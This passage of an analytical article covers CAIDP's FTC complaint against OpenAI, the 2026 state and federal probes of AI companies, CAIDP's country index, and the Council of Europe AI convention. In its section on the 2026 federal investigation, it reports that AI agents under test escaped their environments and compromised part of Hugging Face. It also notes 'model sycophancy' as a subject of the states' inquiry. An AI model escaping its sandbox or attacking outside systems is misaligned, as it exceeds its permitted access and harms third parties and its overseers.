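The commissioners voted 3–0 to issue the orders under a power to conduct studies without a specific law enforcement purpose, so the orders were not a continuation of the 2023 investigation. The order let a company tell FTC staff if it had already given the same information in response to a civil investigative demand, but this does not show whether the earlier OpenAI case was still open.

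State officials went further in June 2026, when Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman following a criminal inquiry that had begun in April (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe*). The suit followed two shootings in which the alleged gunmen had reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning their attacks (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). OpenAI replied that its models had repeatedly encouraged both people to seek real-world support and that it had cooperated with the police.

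That month OpenAI also received a subpoena from a coalition of 42 attorneys general, by The Next Web's (2026) count. They wanted documents on advertising, consumer and health data, the safety of minors and older people, and "model sycophancy", a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with its user. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) posted a separate subpoena in August. OpenAI told Condon that it took the states' concerns seriously and already had protections for children, including age prediction and parental controls.

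The multistate inquiry and CAIDP's complaint both cover privacy, children and misleading claims, and Florida's suit shares the complaint's broad concern with public safety. But CAIDP had relied mostly on documented risks and tests, whereas Florida could point to particular attacks. The states also raised health data, older users and sycophancy, which were new subjects. None of these accounts links the states' actions to CAIDP.

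On 28 September Florida's attorney general asked a court for a temporary order imposing immediate restrictions on OpenAI, arguing that the company's safeguards were too weak. The FTC is not publicly known to have made such a request.

### The federal investigation of 2026

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. An agency spokesperson declined to say more, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reported that the investigation had begun that summer.

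It came after disclosures that AI agents had escaped their test environments and attacked outside computer systems. In one case, models that OpenAI was testing compromised part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But according to Walker (2026), *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, the FTC had started before OpenAI disclosed that breach in July. The disclosure therefore cannot have been the original reason.

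The FTC was again examining possible unfair or deceptive practices. It also planned to request information from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which summarised other outlets' reporting. By 15 October the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Washenko's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* (2026).

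CAIDP had raised public safety and cybersecurity in 2023, and warned of people losing control of AI when it announced the complaint. The new element was an autonomous system that caused damage during testing. The halt CAIDP requested might not have prevented the damage, because it did not cover training or testing. Independent assessment throughout a model's life cycle might have helped, if the assessors had checked the test environment as well as the finished product.

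Unlike CAIDP's complaint, the 2026 investigation also covers OpenAI's competitors. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also had a different motive from CAIDP, which wanted new regulation of the whole industry. Walker reported that Ferguson accused leading AI companies of frightening the public so that policymakers would build a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors.

Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, called the investigation the first major US regulatory action since the reports of rogue AI. The investigation became public a day after AI companies signed a voluntary safety pledge at the White House. News accounts do not connect it to CAIDP's complaint, and neither Rotenberg nor CAIDP appears to have commented on it publicly.

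### The requested relief and the result

In 2023 the FTC opened the investigation CAIDP had asked for, though the complaint may not have been the reason. The agency did not publicly find that OpenAI had violated Section 5. The FTC's known orders to OpenAI, in 2023, 2025 and 2026, each required the company to provide information. None is known to have required independent assessment, compliance with the FTC's AI guidance or a halt to GPT releases.

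The rulemaking has not happened either. In January 2026 Chris Mufarrige, head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" among the agency's planned rules, according to Bloomberg Law. Consumers can report problems with ChatGPT through the FTC's ordinary complaint system, but the agency has not announced the separate public system for reporting AI incidents that CAIDP wanted.

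On 28 September 2026, two days before the FTC confirmed its investigation, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had performed poorly in safety tests. OpenAI made this decision itself, whereas CAIDP had wanted an outside assessor to inform such decisions and a regulator to enforce them.

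## The country index and the campaign for binding AI law, 2020 to 2026

In December 2020, CAIDP published the first edition of the CAIDP Index, which graded countries, including the United States. This was more than two years before CAIDP asked the FTC to act against OpenAI. Rotenberg edited the first edition with more than 20 volunteers. He took the idea from *Privacy and Human Rights*, a survey of privacy law around the world that EPIC and Privacy International published until 2006.

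Participants in CAIDP's training programme, the AI Policy Clinic, now do much of the work on the index. April Yoder, a historian at the University of New Haven, edited the 2025 edition. The 2026 edition has 1,483 contributors and 1,739 pages, according to Rotenberg's May 2026 talk in Toronto, *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance*.

### How CAIDP scores a country

The researchers answer the same twelve questions about every government, mostly from public documents. In CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2020), each "yes" earned one point, each "partly" half a point and each "no" nothing, for a maximum score of 12. CAIDP sorted the countries into five tiers based on the spread of scores, with Tier III in the middle, so a country's tier showed how it compared with the others, not whether it met a fixed standard.

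CAIDP gave the United States a score of 7.5 in that edition and placed it in Tier III. It did not explain each answer separately, so the last column of this table pairs the answers with relevant facts from its report on the country.

| Question | Answer | Points | Relevant facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Endorsed the OECD AI Principles? | Yes | 1 | Endorsed in 2019 |
| 2. Implementing them? | Partly | 0.5 | CAIDP thought no country had fully done so |
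| 3. Endorsed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights? | Yes | 1 | Endorsed |
| 4. Implementing it? | Yes | 1 | Freedom House, a democracy watchdog, rated the country 86 out of 100 |
| 5. Meaningful public participation in AI policy? | Partly | 0.5 | Agencies invited comments, but a national security commission on AI resisted openness |
| 6. Policy documents available to the public? | Yes | 1 | The government published its final proposals |
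| 7. Independent oversight of AI? | Partly | 0.5 | No federal privacy agency |
| 8. Fairness, accountability, transparency, rule of law and fundamental rights in national policy? | Yes | 1 | Executive orders and agency guidance covered similar values |
| 9. Legal right to algorithmic transparency? | Partly | 0.5 | No general federal right, but a new California law gave consumers some access |
| 10. Supported the Universal Guidelines for AI? | Partly | 0.5 | Several cities had restricted facial recognition |
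| 11. Supported the Social Contract for the Age of AI? | No | 0 | No country got full marks |
| 12. Sponsored two AI resolutions by the world's privacy regulators? | No | 0 | Sponsored neither |
| **Total** | | **7.5** | |

CAIDP also criticised the FTC for failing to act on several pending complaints about commercial AI. It did not name them, but Rotenberg had filed such complaints at EPIC, including the one against HireVue. In early March 2023, a few weeks before filing the OpenAI complaint, CAIDP (2023) repeated its concern to a federal advisory committee that the country lacked AI law and a privacy agency.

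The questions have changed since then, so a country's score can change even if its policies don't. CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2023) also scored countries on how they implemented UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. By 2026 CAIDP had removed the questions about the Universal Guidelines and the Social Contract and added one about endorsing the Council of Europe AI convention. It has also updated the last question as privacy regulators adopted new resolutions, including one on generative AI.

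### The 2025 and 2026 rankings

Canada, Japan, Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom led the 80 countries in CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025). Yoder and Christabel Randolph found near-global agreement on principles such as transparency and fairness, but said governments were slow to implement and enforce them. Their *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index* (2025) also reported that 64% of the countries with meaningful AI policies were outside Europe and North America.

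The 2026 edition covers 90 countries. Rotenberg listed Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom in Tier I, France and Germany in Tier II, and China, India and Russia in Tier IV. He did not list Korea in Tier I, although it had passed a national AI law in January 2025. Canada kept its place even though its main AI bill had failed in Parliament. Rotenberg attributed Canada's ranking to "existing strengths", such as its privacy law and rules for automated decisions by government.

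The United States fell back to Tier III, where it had started in 2020. CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2022) had reported that the country was making progress and had opened up its policy process. Rotenberg blamed the fall on the Trump administration, which had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, cut safety research and withdrawn from 66 international organisations, some of them involved in AI governance.

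Those changes might suggest an even lower rating. *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index* (Whitford, 2026) offers one explanation, that state legislatures continued to pass AI laws. The scoring may also have helped, because CAIDP awards points for endorsements even if a later government loses interest. The United States endorsed the OECD AI Principles in 2019 and signed the Council of Europe convention in 2024.

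### What the scores measure

A single endorsement could change how countries ranked in the index. In 2020 Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, scored 6.0 and reached Tier III, while Taiwan, a democracy, scored 5.5 and fell into Tier IV. Saudi Arabia got a full point for endorsing the OECD AI Principles, which the G20 had also adopted. Taiwan, which belongs to neither organisation, got no points for that question and would have finished ahead without it.

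Some of the other answers are hard to defend. CAIDP gave Saudi Arabia full marks for public participation and the United Kingdom none, although it wrote in its own evaluation that participation was encouraged there. It gave EU countries a full point for algorithmic transparency because European law included a right to it, and put off checking whether they had implemented that right. CAIDP also printed two different totals each for Poland and Turkey, though neither discrepancy changed the country's tier.

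Rotenberg acknowledged the basic problem in his preface to the first edition: "Endorsement is easy to measure; implementation, not so much." CAIDP therefore scored the two separately and relied on outside evidence for implementation, such as news reports and the assessments of human rights groups. In the 2023 edition, it tied the human rights score to Freedom House's labels of "Free", "Partly Free" and "Not Free", which made the scoring more consistent but no more specific to AI.

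The same edition took the opposite approach to the OECD AI Principles. CAIDP gave Canada, France, Japan and Korea top marks for implementation, describing them as central to the development and implementation of the Principles. Their role in development should not have counted, because a government can help write a standard without following it.

Equal weighting is also a choice, and it gives a country as much credit for endorsing the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights as for creating an independent body to oversee AI. In 2020 that first question barely affected the ranking, because 29 of the 30 countries got full marks on it. A researcher who cared most about enforcement could reasonably give more weight to oversight and legal rights, and would get a different order.

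CAIDP also rates governments on texts that it promotes. *About the Center for AI and Digital Policy* lists promoting the Universal Guidelines among CAIDP's goals. Four of the original twelve questions were about texts that Rotenberg had helped to write or promote: two on the OECD AI Principles, one on the Universal Guidelines and one on the Social Contract. The Social Contract came from the Boston Global Forum, whose chair, Michael Dukakis, had also founded the institute that then housed CAIDP.

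This affected the 2020 tiers. Australia, Japan and Korea each got half a point for the Guidelines and half a point for the Social Contract, and reached Tier II with 8.5. Sweden got nothing for either and finished in Tier III with 7.5. Without those two questions, all four would have scored 7.5.

Replacing the two texts with a treaty and a UNESCO recommendation, both negotiated by governments, made the index less dependent on Rotenberg's own projects. Rotenberg says the current scores rest on "objective, verifiable actions by national governments". A treaty signature is verifiable, but CAIDP decides that signing this treaty earns a point, and it also campaigns for governments to sign it.

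Different criteria could produce a very different result. The research site Comparitech scores countries on the contents of their AI laws, and its *AI legislation* gives Kazakhstan 11 out of 14 for a law that took effect in January 2026, whereas Kazakhstan came last in CAIDP's 2020 ranking. Much of the gap may reflect the new law, but a strong law alone would not earn many points from CAIDP, which also asks about human rights and public participation.

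### The Council of Europe AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, began studying a legal framework for AI in 2019. In 2020, its parliamentary assembly said that voluntary standards and self-regulation had not done enough to protect human rights. CAIDP submitted its views on legal standards in 2021 and, in the 2023 index, recommended that countries adopt a comprehensive, legally binding AI convention.

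In January 2023 the negotiators moved the drafting to a group open only to governments that might join the convention, which excluded civil society observers. Hickok, Rotenberg and their colleague Karine Caunes protested in "The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy," an article on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog. CAIDP and other groups wanted the convention to cover private companies as well as public bodies, and opposed a blanket exemption for national security.

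The convention opened for signature in September 2024. Each country that joins must:

- make sure that AI systems within its scope are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their life cycle;
- adopt measures on transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability;
- give people remedies for violations of their rights, including a way to complain and enough information to contest a decision;
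- assess and manage risks, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban;
- set up independent and effective oversight.

These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, governments must address the risks but can either apply the convention's obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures". Rotenberg counts keeping private companies within the convention's scope as a success for civil society. The success is partial, because a government could join without giving these companies the same duties as public bodies.

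CAIDP also failed to get what it wanted on national security. Governments need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international human rights law. The convention excludes national defence and most research and development on systems not yet in use.

The Council of Europe's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* describes the convention as the first internationally binding legal text on AI. Countries that sign the convention must also ratify it before its obligations bind them. It takes effect about three months after five countries have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. According to Rotenberg, it had 45 signatories by May 2026, a count that includes the EU's member states, for which the EU signed as a bloc. He was still asking whether enough countries would ratify it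 to bring it into force. Yoder and Randolph had written, prematurely, a year earlier that it "went into force".

CAIDP has campaigned for governments to sign and ratify the convention. In May 2025 Rotenberg published a commentary on it in *International Legal Materials*. He told his Toronto audience that the convention was the most significant milestone in international AI governance since the OECD AI Principles, and that it set minimum standards while preserving national sovereignty. The United States signed under Biden, but Rotenberg says the Trump administration has disengaged from the treaty.

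### Laws, red lines and the United Nations

Rotenberg has long wanted the United States to have a comprehensive privacy law and an independent agency to enforce people's rights. He argued for both in letters to the New York Times before he founded CAIDP, which applied the idea to AI by asking in its index whether each country has an independent oversight body. CAIDP supported the Biden administration's AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding set of principles, and pressed the White House budget office to write rules for federal agencies' use of AI. In May 2025 it urged state attorneys general to oppose federal plans to override state AI laws. Those laws may have kept the United States in the middle of the 2026 ranking.

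Rotenberg also wants governments to ban some uses of AI, which he calls "red lines". The first index recommended ending the use of facial recognition for mass surveillance, and CAIDP later called for a ban on other forms of mass biometric identification. By 2025 CAIDP was recommending a ban on systems that undermine human rights or democratic values. It would cover more uses than a ban on facial recognition, but governments would have to agree on what undermines democracy before anyone could enforce it.

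Two of the other 2025 recommendations concern individual cases. One would let people learn how an algorithm reached a decision and contest it, and the other would set rules on who is liable when AI causes harm. Rejected job applicants, for example, would have a remedy without needing to persuade the FTC to open a case.

At the United Nations, CAIDP wants the Human Rights Council to appoint a special rapporteur on AI and human rights. Special rapporteurs are independent experts who investigate a subject, question governments and publish reports, but they cannot impose penalties. CAIDP argues that a rapporteur could respond quickly to new problems and would complement the UN's scientific panel on AI. It has sent the council's leaders several letters. Rotenberg also argued for the post in the *Journal of AI Law and Regulation* in 2024.

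In November 2026, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues wrote in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that António Guterres was leaving as UN Secretary-General at a critical moment. In July the UN had held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, where the scientific panel published preliminary evidence of human rights violations and harm to children and women. Rotenberg and his co-authors want Guterres's successor to build on that report and on the programmes Guterres announced there, including a child safety pledge and a fund for AI. They also point to the continuing talks on a binding instrument for autonomous weapons.

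CAIDP says it contributed to this system by proposing an international AI panel to the UN's advisory body, whose report helped lead to the scientific panel. The UN has relied mainly on recommendations, reports and pledges, so even a Secretary-General who supported CAIDP's agenda would need governments to turn it into law.

### The case against binding law

Opponents of a general AI law argue that it would slow innovation. The National Taxpayers Union wrote in *Developing a Flexible, Innovation-Focused US Approach to AI Governance* that the federal government had "rightly avoided" a one-size-fits-all framework. The group preferred arrangements such as regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision, and wanted the United States to work with other countries on AI norms through bodies such as the OECD. The Trump administration goes further, with a policy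 that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes as enhancing US dominance in AI and removing regulatory barriers.

Rotenberg replies that the Tier I countries show that "robust governance and innovation can coexist". These countries do have both, but the CAIDP Index cannot show whether stricter rules held them back, because CAIDP deliberately leaves out investment, patents and employment. His opponents have a similar problem. US private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, but that figure alone does not show how much of the investment depended on light regulation. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which had called for binding rules, has also said that Europe should not limit itself to regulating AI while the most advanced work takes place in the United States and China.

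Weak enforcement is a more serious objection to the convention. Countries that join must report to a conference of the parties, and they settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The convention creates no court and no fines. Rotenberg answers that it is still stronger than the OECD and UNESCO texts, because it is binding and requires governments to provide oversight and remedies at home. It is stronger as a legal text, but its effect would depend on national regulators, and his experience with the FTC shows how little an advocacy group can do when a regulator does not act.

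Governments have also repeatedly chosen voluntary measures. NTIA, a US telecommunications agency, has noted that the Biden administration obtained safety commitments from leading AI developers. Congress has mostly passed narrower provisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. In September 2026, twenty governments and the EU adopted a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", a political statement rather than a treaty. The Council of Europe itself signed a cooperation agreement with Microsoft in 2026 to promote human rights in AI (Council of Europe, 2026).

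Voluntary measures are quicker to agree on and easier to revise as the technology changes, but Rotenberg objects that nobody can enforce them. The law firm White & Case makes the same legal point about the AI principles of the OECD, the UN and the G7. Some governments are now moving towards law. *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026) reported that in September Italy adopted rules on liability under the EU's AI Act and Australian legislators introduced an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

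Companies can also set stricter limits than governments do. Rotenberg calls this "regulatory inversion" in the title of a 2026 article about private AI governance that "exceeds state constraints". OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra would be an example, though the company is free to reverse it.
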